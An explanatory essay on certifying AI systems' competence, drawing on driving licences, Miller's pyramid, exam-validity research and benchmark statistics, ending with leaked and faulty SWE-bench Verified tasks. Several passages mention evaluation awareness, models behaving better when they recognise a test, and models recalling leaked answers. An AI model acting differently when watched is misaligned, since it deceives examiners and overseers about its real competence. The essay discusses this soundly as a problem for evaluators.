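# Certifying the competence of AI systems with benchmarks, knowledge tests and field trials

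## What a multi-part competence certificate is

A competence certificate is an examiner's formal statement that a person or machine can do a specific job to a set standard under stated conditions. The most familiar example is the driving licence, which an examiner grants on several kinds of evidence. Regulators and researchers are now considering the same approach for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that drive cars, advise patients or carry out office work with little supervision. A multi-part certificate for such a system would be based on automated exercises, questions about the rules of the job, and supervised performance of the job. The idea is most developed in driving and medicine.

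### The driving licence

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, a University of Michigan white paper, found that most American licensing tests examine vision, knowledge of traffic law and driving skill. Examiners check eyesight and knowledge indoors and skill on the road. They test all three because driving depends on sight, people have to learn the law, skill comes with practice, and people differ in each. Licensing uses a conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to pass every part, so an excellent driver who fails the eye test gets no licence. Under a compensatory rule, which averages the parts, good driving could make up for bad eyesight.

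Sivak and Schoettle argued that self-driving cars should take a licensing test, as human drivers do, because manufacturers' sensors, maps and software differ and so will their cars' performance on the road. The trade magazine CIO reported that they would test each new model rather than every car. This saves a great deal of testing, but it makes a false pass (certifying a system that is not competent) more harmful than with a human, because it puts a whole fleet of bad drivers on the road instead of one.

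A test written for people also has gaps when a machine takes it, because examiners leave out whatever all humans can do, and a machine may fail at those things. No American state checked whether a driver could recognise a downed power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can. Computer vision had trouble with such scenes in 2015, though that may no longer be true.

The knowledge part is also awkward, because human drivers break the traffic code all the time. Sivak and Schoettle expected that programming the code into a car would be fairly easy. But people exceed the limit by a few miles per hour and roll through stop signs, and a car that merges at the legal speed into faster traffic can be a hazard. Google's developers were already trying to make their cars drive more like people, which included cutting corners and crossing double yellow lines. The white paper leaves open whether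 a car should pass its test by obeying the law or by disobeying it, but an examiner would need an answer. A test of conduct needs a specification, meaning written rules for what a system should and should not do, and somebody has to decide whether to base those rules on the statute or on ordinary good driving.

American states license young drivers in stages, from a permit for supervised driving to a restricted licence and then a full one, on the reasoning that easy driving prepares a novice for hard driving. Sivak and Schoettle denied that this applies to machines. A car either has the hardware and software to drive at night or it does not, and more daytime driving will not supply a missing sensor. This argument is convincing for sensors but less so for software that learns from data, since some of what a system learns by day, such as how cyclists behave at junctions, plausibly helps it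 after dark. The white paper says its argument is compatible with machine learning but does not explain how.

It does keep the restricted licence for another purpose. A manufacturer confident in its system except at night and in snow could get a provisional licence that excludes both, then apply for a full one after an update and a new test. Exclusions like these define a certificate's operating conditions: the tasks, places, users and circumstances it covers.

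### Miller's pyramid

Medical educators have a more general scheme, which goes back to the physician George Miller's article *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). It divides clinical competence into a four-level pyramid. At the bottom, a student "knows" the facts. Above that, the student "knows how" to apply them to a problem, then "shows how" in a staged setting, and at the top "does" the work in ordinary practice. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that no single method of assessment could capture medical practice. He also held that each level needs its own methods.

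Later research on examinations supports him. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) reviewed that research in *The assessment of professional competence* and concluded that any one form of assessment covers only one level. Even within a level, a candidate's performance on one patient case was a poor predictor of performance on the next case in the same field, and examiners needed at least three to four hours of testing for minimally reliable scores. They wrote that "one measure is no measure". It would be rash to assume that AI systems perform more consistently from case to case than medical students do.

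AI researchers have begun to borrow the pyramid. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of language models in medical reasoning, uses it as the background for grading what these models can do. The four main kinds of AI test correspond roughly to the pyramid's levels, as follows.

| Level | Typical test of a medical student | Nearest test of an AI system | Where the fit is loose |
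|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Factual questions | Knowledge test: whether a system can state the facts, rules and limits that its job requires | A system may state a rule correctly and still break it at work |
| Knows how | Written patient cases | Benchmark: a fixed set of tasks that a system performs and a program scores | Benchmarks range from plain recall to long practical tasks |
| Shows how | Stations with actors as patients | Simulated practice test: the job in a staged setting, such as a simulator, a closed track or a consultation with an actor | A system may recognise the staging |
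| Does | Records and observation of normal practice | Field trial: the job done for real users, under supervision or study conditions | Supervision makes the work less than ordinary |

Benchmarks fit the pyramid worst, because the word "benchmark" describes a way of scoring and not a level of competence. One has to read a benchmark's questions to place it. Even a multiple-choice benchmark may test more than "knows". Van der Vleuten and colleagues point out that what a test measures depends much more on the task it sets than on the form of the answer. Scores on multiple-choice questions correlated strongly with scores on elaborate written patient simulations, and the written certifying examinations in the United States and Canada have moved entirely to short scenarios that call for applied knowledge.

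Norcini (2003) points out in *Work based assessment* that watching a doctor at work counts as "does", the top level, only if the observation is routine or covert. Otherwise the doctor is taking a test. A field trial in which a supervisor stands ready to step in therefore falls somewhere between "shows how" and "does". Covert observation is easy with software, since logs can record every action. But some AI models have shown evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave better than usual during a trial, as a doctor might when watched.

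Even real practice gives ambiguous evidence. Norcini called patients' outcomes the best measure of a doctor's quality but listed several obstacles to using them. Teams deliver care, so one doctor rarely causes an outcome alone. Patients with the same illness differ in how sick they are, doctors see different mixes of patients, and a sound estimate requires many patients. The same problems arise when an AI system works alongside a clinician. Norcini also called it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that workplace assessment is better than tests, which is a reason not to treat a field trial as conclusive.

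Educators can assume that a student who performs well on the wards has learned the underlying knowledge. Examiners can't assume this about an AI system, which may have learned to perform in a quite different way, so the lower parts of the certificate are still necessary even when the system does well on the upper parts. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion an examiner draws from a test result, in this case that the system is competent. The most doubtful step in reaching that conclusion is usually extrapolation from performance in a test to performance in practice.

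*Entrustment Decision Making* (Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding a fifth level, "trusted", above "does", the highest of Miller's four levels. A supervisor who lets a trainee work alone goes beyond what anyone has observed, by accepting the risks of the task and judging that the trainee has enough experience to cope with the unexpected. Anyone who certifies an AI system for unsupervised work has to accept the same kind of risk and make the same kind of judgement.

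### The vehicle and its operator

Regulators have traditionally certified the car, aircraft or medical device and separately licensed the person who operates it. An autonomous system is both the device and its operator, and neither procedure was designed to assess the two together.

A University of Maryland thesis, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes how naval aviation clears aircraft and qualifies pilots separately. When officials clear an aircraft as safe for flight, they certify that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission with it. The clearance is an engineering process for reducing risk. The thesis describes qualifying the pilot as largely a matter of trust, since a commanding officer relies on the pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. Removing the pilot therefore removes a condition on which the aircraft's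 clearance depends. The thesis found no existing method for certifying a vehicle to make a pilot's decisions.

The thesis proposes first breaking down what qualified pilots do into basic requirements, then using these to specify the envelope within which the vehicle may act autonomously. Mathematical analysis of that specification yields a protocol that software developers can follow to keep the vehicle inside the envelope. The thesis also analyses flight-test data from an autonomous system performing a task reserved for pilots. The system completed the task under controlled conditions, but not under unanticipated conditions in which a pilot would have used judgement. A third part uses modelling and simulation to examine failing sensors, and proposes an objective measure of when the vehicle's picture of its situation is no longer adequate.

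The flight-test result matters most here. Engineering evidence covered the expected cases, but the system failed in unexpected ones, which the commanding officer's trust used to cover. Ten Cate and colleagues had the same kind of cases in mind with their fifth level. The results come from one system and one task, so they do not show that autonomous systems in general fail in such cases, but they suggest that an examiner should look there.

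Another response is to license the company. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned technology firms that they may need authorisation if they build AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) for financial services. A firm cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a mere provider. Authorisation settles who answers to the regulator, but it doesn't show whether the agent is good at the work.

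### Certificates of process, and leaderboards

Many existing AI certificates cover how the developer works. Such a certificate of process is not a certificate of competence, because a developer with good processes can still produce an incompetent system, just as a driving school with excellent lesson plans can still turn out a bad driver.

The clearest case is the voluntary scheme described in *Certification of processes for AI*, from LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. LNE's auditors examine how a company in any sector designs, develops, evaluates and maintains functions based on machine learning. They return after 12 and 24 months, and the certificate comes up for renewal after three years. The standard expressly sets no requirements for the AI function itself. An auditor can confirm that a company has a protocol for testing its system against its own specifications,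 but the scheme sets no minimum level of performance. LNE nonetheless advertises the certificate to buyers as a source of confidence in the performance of what they buy, which seems more than a process audit can deliver.

A Swiss scheme, built by researchers in Zurich with the certification company CertX, comes closer to assessing the product itself. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, derives the scheme's objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and identifies 95 technical methods for assessing AI models. An applicant can meet an objective through a process, documentation or a technical method, so the scheme does involve measuring the system. However, 62 of the 139 objectives concern human oversight and only 2 concern safety. One of the published examples requires the applicant to define its own performance metrics, state the expected performance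 and justify the choice. That may be unavoidable in a scheme meant for every kind of AI, since no single pass mark could suit both a tumour detector and a chatbot. A competence certificate avoids this problem because it names the job first, so the pass mark can be set for that job.

Leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models by benchmark score, measure systems directly but include no judgment of whether a system is competent. A leaderboard has no pass mark and no operating conditions, and no examiner is accountable for a wrong decision. Even the top model on a medical leaderboard may be unfit to see patients, though the tenth may be adequate for booking their appointments.

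### What exists in late 2026

Certification of this kind is furthest along for driverless vehicles. National authorities and the United Nations have approval rules that rely heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In medicine, Utah has run a state-supervised pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. ARIA, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combines several kinds of test, but its stated purpose is research, not certification.

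Britain has the most developed plans for medical AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that in February 2026 commissioners discussed "earned autonomy", under which developers with a strong record of responsible practice would face a lighter check before sale. This would assess the developer, and the chair stressed that the idea was theoretical. The commission also took up a proposal to assess the AI system itself. Under this proposal, oversight of AI agents should "mirror" the assessment of health professionals, with agents showing their capability over time before taking on harder work, according to pslhub's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, which relays reporting by the health journal HSJ.

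The final recommendations followed the second path. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release of 10 September, compares the proposed staged authorisations to the L-plates of learner drivers. New models would work under close supervision until real-world results justified fuller approval. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations. But according to *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, it has so far committed only to exploring staged authorisation, with a timetable due by spring 2027.

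No general competence certificate for AI agents appears to exist yet. The "AI Agent Builder" certification, announced in April in *New Microsoft Certified* (LibertyMunson, 2026), is for people who build agents. The nearest thing to a certificate for agents themselves is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it combines an annual audit of more than 50 controls with quarterly technical retests. The retests check for harmful or out-of-scope answers, among other things, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

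These tests of the system are useful, but they do not establish skill at a job. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, whose agents work for audit and advisory firms, obtained the certificate for security, safety and reliability in May 2026. An accounting firm would still need separate evidence that the agents can audit a set of accounts.

Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, including which tools and data flows. Another concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose fees came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. This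 gives the company a reason to catch agents that cause insured losses, but less reason to catch those that are merely bad at their work.

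## When a test result is evidence of competence

An examiner who certifies an AI system has seen it do a limited number of tasks and vouches for its performance on a much larger number that nobody has seen it do. The psychometrician Michael Kane divided the reasoning that connects the two into four inferences, which Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) apply to professional exams in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*. Scoring goes from what a candidate did to a score. Generalisation goes from that score to the average the candidate would get over all tasks of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from that average to performance in practice. The last inference is the decision, such as granting a licence.

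All four inferences have to hold, so careful scoring can't make up for a doubtful extrapolation. Bolder claims need more evidence. Claiming that a system scored 95% on a test requires only the scoring inference, but claiming that it is fit to treat patients requires all four.

### A worked example

A hypothetical AI system reads a patient's prescription renewal request and medical record, then approves the renewal, refuses it or passes it to a doctor. An examiner tests the system on 200 invented requests for which a panel of pharmacists has agreed the right answers, and it gets 190 right.

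The scoring may be faulty, either because the panel made mistakes or because some requests have two defensible answers. The score of 95% also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the system made. Sending ten routine requests to a doctor wastes some time, but approving ten dangerous drug combinations could kill someone, so a scheme that takes off one mark for either mistake is a poor guide to safety. The score is also valid only if the system has not seen the questions before, which is hard to guarantee when it was trained on much of the internet.

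How far the result generalises depends on how many requests the examiner used and how they were chosen. If the 200 requests are a random sample of all renewal requests, the system's true success rate probably lies between about 91% and 97%. Rare errors are harder to rule out. Even if the system made no dangerous approvals in the test, its true rate of dangerous approvals could be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 per 10,000 renewals. These figures mean little if the sample isn't random. A test made up mostly of requests for common blood-pressure tablets is no evidence that the system is safe with lithium, where the margin between a useful dose and a toxic one is narrow.

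Repeated attempts also weaken the inference, because they give a candidate more chances to pass by luck, and a software developer can submit a new version every week. Suppose an incompetent system has a 10% chance of passing on any one set of fresh questions. Over five independent attempts, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. Margolis and colleagues describe several remedies that examiners have discussed, including averaging a candidate's attempts and raising the pass mark for later ones. A higher mark for repeat candidates raises legal worries about equal treatment when the candidates are people, but presumably not when they are software.

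Extrapolation from a test to practice can fail even if the system would do well on every request the examiner could have invented. Real records leave out medicines that patients bought elsewhere. Patients forget things, or learn which answers get a renewal approved. Margolis and colleagues point out that a doctor who picks the right answer in an exam may not do the same in practice. An AI system may also behave differently in practice if it can recognise a test.

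Even if the system gets 95% of renewals right in practice, an examiner still has to decide whether that is good enough. The answer depends on how often doctors get renewals wrong and how many patients run out of medicine while waiting for one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, warn that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark doesn't fit the consequences of a mistake. They recommend setting the largest acceptable risk at the outset and demanding more evidence where a mistake could do more harm. The decision must also stay within the evidence, so a test of renewals is no basis for letting the system start a patient on a new drug.

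### Construct validity

An examiner can directly measure the share of renewals that a system gets right, and Salaudeen and colleagues call such a quantity a criterion. A quality such as clinical reasoning is a construct, which nobody can measure directly, so a test has to stand in for it. Construct validity is how well the test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from a 1955 paper on psychological tests by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A test score can therefore support one claim but not another.

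Salaudeen and colleagues show this with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score.

- The narrowest is that the system can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. For this, the questions must cover the subject (content validity) and the result must hold in other settings (external validity). Experts wrote the questions, which helps, though they may have left out some topics.
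- A broader claim is that the system can answer scientific questions in general. This needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on other tests, which is called criterion validity. The paper that introduced GPQA compares systems with human experts but has no evidence on later performance, such as results in real graduate exams.
- The broadest claim is that the system has a general ability to reason. This needs construct validity, and the evidence is weak. The GPQA paper doesn't compare scores with other tests of reasoning, and a system might score well through specialised knowledge or memory.

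Inferring from a high GPQA score that a system is good at medical diagnosis requires several more steps, because scientific and medical reasoning may be different abilities.

This is another reason for a certificate to name a job. A claim about renewing prescriptions is mostly a claim about a criterion, an outcome that can be measured directly. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a test may be valid for predicting a criterion even if nobody agrees on what ability the test measures, so an examiner can leave open whether the system really reasons. This seems right for routine renewals but less so for situations that nobody foresaw, where the examiner has no record to predict from and has to rely on a construct, an abstract ability such as good judgement.

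Researchers check whether tests measure the intended ability by looking at how their scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two classic requirements. Tests of the same ability should rank systems similarly (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). In the simplest statistical model, a system's score on test *i* is *λᵢf + eᵢ*, where *f* is the system's level of the underlying ability, *λᵢ* is how strongly the test depends on it, and *eᵢ* is everything specific to the test, including luck. Scores on several tests of medication safety should share an *f*. If they correlate as strongly with essay-writing scores as with one another, the tests may be measuring general language skill.

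Before any of that, somebody has to define the construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a loose background concept from a systematised one, which is an explicit definition. The test and its measurements come after the definition. They argue that AI researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the test. For the renewal system, "safe prescribing" is a loose concept. An explicit definition would have to settle, among other things, whether refusing a patient a medicine he needs counts as unsafe.

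In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers do this work. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these down to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

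Their main counts were as follows.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Tasks taken only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

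Even among the definitions that papers gave, 47.8% were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". The 31.2% figure matters most for certification, because a comparison with a more realistic setting comes closest, of everything in the table, to evidence that test results extrapolate.

One of the review's examples shows how a borrowed test can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on AIME questions is therefore little guide to how well it would handle larger numbers. An examiner who borrowed questions from a pharmacists' exam might have a similar problem.

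The percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and it stops in 2024, before most current tests of AI agents. However, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, still describes attention to construct validity as limited.

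A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never showed that it was, and one that fails as a test of reasoning may still be a decent test of something narrower. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore seems to go too far when it concludes that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". An examiner should ask the developer which claim a score is supposed to support, and refuse broader claims until there is evidence for them.

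### How well human exams predict practice

Ideally, the evidence for an exam would show that people who pass go on to do the job competently and people who fail do not. Licensing bodies can hardly ever collect evidence about those who fail, because people without a licence never practise. AI examiners could collect it by letting a renewal system that failed the test draft decisions alongside doctors who make the real ones, and counting how often the drafts were wrong. This would at least show whether the test was failing the right systems, though not how patients would have reacted to them.

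Because certification is voluntary for doctors, researchers can compare certified doctors with uncertified ones. Margolis and colleagues cite research in which certified specialists in internal medicine were about a fifth as likely as uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. In another study, heart-attack patients had 19% lower mortality if a certified internist or cardiologist treated them. But doctors who choose to get certified may already be more diligent, so certification may not explain all of the difference.

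The most detailed evidence on a compulsory exam comes from Canada. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. The exam consisted of 20 cases in which doctors talked to and examined actors playing patients, while trained physicians graded the doctors. The study counted complaints to the medical regulators up to 2005, excluding those the regulators rejected after investigation. That left 696 complaints, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one.

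Doctors whose communication scores were in the bottom quarter had 4.26 complaints per 100 years of practice, against 2.51 for those in the top quarter. After adjusting for sex, specialty, country of training and province, the rate was 52% higher in the bottom quarter than in the top quarter (95% confidence interval 30% to 78%). The communication score was based on only three or four of the cases and had a reliability of just 0.41, so better measurement would probably have shown a stronger relationship.

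Scores on the other parts of the clinical exam, which covered history-taking and physical examination, and diagnosis and management, had no relationship to complaints. One part of an earlier written exam did predict complaints well. It asked only about decisions where a mistake could affect what happened to the patient. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on this part had a 51% higher complaint rate. The same difference in scores was associated with a 38% higher rate for communication and a 25% higher rate for ordinary multiple-choice questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the study suggests that a test higher up Miller's pyramid doesn't always predict better, and that a staged consultation may be less informative than a written question about the right decision.

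Supervisors' judgements also have some predictive value. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,340 American doctors. Those rated below the graduation target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice.

Kane himself gives little weight to studies that correlate an exam with some later measure, because the later measure then needs its own validity argument. The Canadian results support his point. After adjustment, doctors in Quebec had about half the complaint rate of doctors in Ontario, and surgeons had more than twice the rate of medical specialists. Differences in competence are unlikely to explain all of that. Patients' willingness to complain, the regulators' procedures and the nature of the work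 probably matter as well.

The prediction is also much better for groups than for individuals. About two-thirds of the complaints in the Canadian study were against doctors outside the bottom quarter for communication. A medical regulator can accept this because it licenses thousands of people, and an exam that screens out some of the weaker ones lowers the average rate of harm. An examiner of AI systems may have only a few candidates, each of which could serve more patients than any doctor, so a modest improvement in the odds is less useful.

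The examiner also can't easily repeat the Canadian study with AI systems. That study needed thousands of candidates to find a difference of about 50%, and there aren't thousands of independently built prescription systems. A more feasible study would follow each certified system over a very large number of cases. This could show how far that system's test score was from its performance in practice, but many such studies would be needed to show how well the test predicts performance in general.

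### What a human licence takes for granted

All the Canadian doctors had finished medical school, and they typically took the clinical exam after at least a year of further training. The study therefore shows that an exam can distinguish among people who already have extensive training, but not what the same exam would reveal about a candidate without that training.

Some safety engineers make a similar objection to driving tests for autonomous cars. A human driver has to pass a test and also be old enough, about 16 in most American states. A 12-year-old who drives well and knows every traffic rule still can't get a licence, or even a learner's permit, because driving takes maturity as well as skill. A driver has to notice when something is wrong, improvise when something strange happens, allow for other people's mistakes and stop the car safely when it breaks down. No item on the test measures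 these abilities, and a short drive around town gives a candidate little chance to show them.

The age limit supports the inference that Kane calls extrapolation. An examiner can infer a good deal from 20 minutes of competent driving because the driver has spent 16 years learning about the world. The same 20 minutes support a much weaker inference about new software. Completing the test without a crash is very little evidence that the car is safe, although a crash would show that it is unsafe.

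The objection assumes that examiners can usually take something for granted in human candidates that they have to establish separately for machines. This can be true even though age is a crude measure of maturity and plenty of 16-year-olds drive badly.

The engineers suggest requiring evidence of a rigorous development process in place of a minimum age of 16. Such evidence is useful, particularly for faults too rare to turn up in a test, but it has the same limits as any certificate of process. The examiner could also test some parts of maturity, for example by blocking a sensor, closing a road without warning or sending the prescription system a third request this month to replace "lost" opioids. These tests would cover only the kinds of problems somebody had anticipated. Requiring both would make sense because they are likely to miss different faults.

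### Trust and prediction

The maturity objection doesn't affect another argument for driving tests. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Science Robotics, 2026) that familiar licensing routines such as driving exams may be better than technical checklists at building trust in autonomous systems. This claim is about how people will respond to a certificate, not how well the certified system will perform. A road test might reassure the public but predict almost nothing about performance, even if a long technical file that reassures nobody would predict accidents quite well.

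The two claims also need different evidence. To test the claim about trust, researchers could tell one group of people that a car had passed a driving exam and another group that the same car had met a technical standard. To test the claim about prediction, they would need to follow cars on the road and compare their records with their test results.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre for automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that developers whose vehicles had passed a driving test would meet less resistance from cities. He also said that a basic competency test should be easy for any company confident enough to deploy its cars on a large scale, and acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. Such a test could keep out the worst systems, which is worth doing. But if every serious company passes easily, cities can't use the result to judge which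 company's cars are safer.

TUM's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), a presentation from the Technical University of Munich and its partners, invited companies to earn an openly symbolic German licence before that year's IAA Mobility trade fair. The inspection company DEKRA would test the cars beforehand, but they already needed approval for public roads and had to carry a safety driver. The organisers' invitation promised a ceremony with press coverage and called the licence "a strong message for your communication work". DEKRA's tests may have been thorough, but the licence gave a car no new permissions.

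People quickly adopt the comparison with a human driving licence. In June 2026, Germany's TÜV association, which represents technical inspection companies, demonstrated in Berlin the kind of drive that could form part of a robotaxi's approval. Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren* described it as a robotaxi taking its driving test.

More trust is good if the systems deserve it, since people who wrongly distrust a safe robotaxi may choose a more dangerous way to travel. The risk is that people will assume too much when a test has a familiar name. Someone who hears that a car has passed its driving test will probably expect it to act as a human driver would, including noticing when something is badly wrong and pulling over, even if the examiner never checked for this.

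## Automated benchmarks

Researchers build most benchmarks to compare AI models. A comparison needs no pass mark and can still be useful with some bad questions, because a bad question usually lowers every model's score. Errors matter more when an examiner uses a benchmark to certify a system. The tasks must resemble the job, the scorer must agree with experts, and the developer must not have seen the questions. The examiner must also specify the test conditions and choose a pass mark.

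### Turning a benchmark into an examination

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes with ten members including Singapore, Britain and the United States, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside testers. It warns that automation leads testers to favour whatever a program can score. In the prescription example, a program can easily check whether the system approved, refused or forwarded a request, but not whether its note to the doctor was useful.

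Examiners also can't rely on their own sense of which questions are hard. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, analysed the results of 22 language models. On a subset of the GPQA science questions, difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. An exam that looks demanding to pharmacists may therefore be easy for a machine, or the reverse.

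FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, tests models under strict conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that every model gets the same instructions and may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. A model may use at most 1,000,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per problem and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The answer is a small piece of code that returns a number or formula, and it scores one point or none. When answers are too varied for this method, testers often use another language model as the grader. The International Network advises them to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

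Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, publishes only two of the 43 problems. An examiner needs a much larger private bank of questions, since every retake requires new ones. Keeping the bank private is also hard, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to the developer. For data security, Epoch AI ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through another company's servers. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a test programme that began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment.

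Testers often have to adjust their instructions before a model performs well, and adjusting them on the exam questions inflates the score. The International Network suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. If every question has to stay secret, this split uses up most of the secret questions on tuning. An examiner could instead publish a practice set for developers to tune on and save all the secret questions for the exam.

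The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help with setting the pass mark, which has to be based on what the job requires.

### How precise a score is

Suppose the examiner sets the pass mark at 88% and the prescription system gets 180 of 200 requests right, or 90%. If the requests are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 86% to 94%. Since 88% lies inside the interval, the test can't show whether the system meets the standard.

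If the examiner ignores this and passes any system with at least 176 right answers, a system whose true rate is 86% will pass about one time in four. The examiner could instead require the whole interval to lie above 88%, but then a system whose true rate is 90% will fail about four times in five. Reducing both errors requires more questions. With a score of 90%, the whole interval lies above 88% only if the test has at least about 865 questions.

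Under a sensible rule, a system would pass if its interval lies above the pass mark, fail if the interval lies below it, and otherwise answer more questions. The examiner should set the maximum number of questions in advance and correct for checking the results repeatedly, which gives a weak system extra chances to pass, as retakes do.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 200 questions concern 40 patients, with five questions about each. A system that misreads a patient's kidney function may get all five wrong. If results within each group of *m* questions have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the interval widens to about 83% to 97%, and the 200 questions are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. Adding 40 patients would narrow the interval far more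 than adding five questions about each existing patient.

Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors accounting for repeats can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report.

An examiner can still learn something about a model's consistency by repeating questions. NIST found that models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get the same table questions right or wrong every time, but were less consistent on the logic questions. This difference matters for certification because an examiner may be able to exclude a predictable weakness from the operating conditions, but not an erratic one.

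NIST also found that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. A certificate depends on performance across that wider population, so it requires a wider confidence interval.

A benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems then in the test, or 13%, in each of two runs under somewhat different conditions. The two sets of six differed, so counting a problem as solved if the model solved it in either run gives eight, or 17%. That rule is reasonable if someone using the system can recognise the better of two answers, but it is a bad rule for a system that acts on its first answer.

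### Leaked and broken questions

A question has leaked if a model saw it, or its answer, in training. Leaks have been a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a change, called a patch. The model succeeds if the patch passes a set of hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are public too.

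OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. This shows that the tasks had leaked. OpenAI also found evidence that exposure made success more likely, but did not report how much it raised scores.

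The same investigation found that many questions were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that the task description omitted, and others checked for features that were not part of the task. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning which software release had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description omitted. With a pass mark of 90%, a model would have had little chance of passing unless it remembered the answers.

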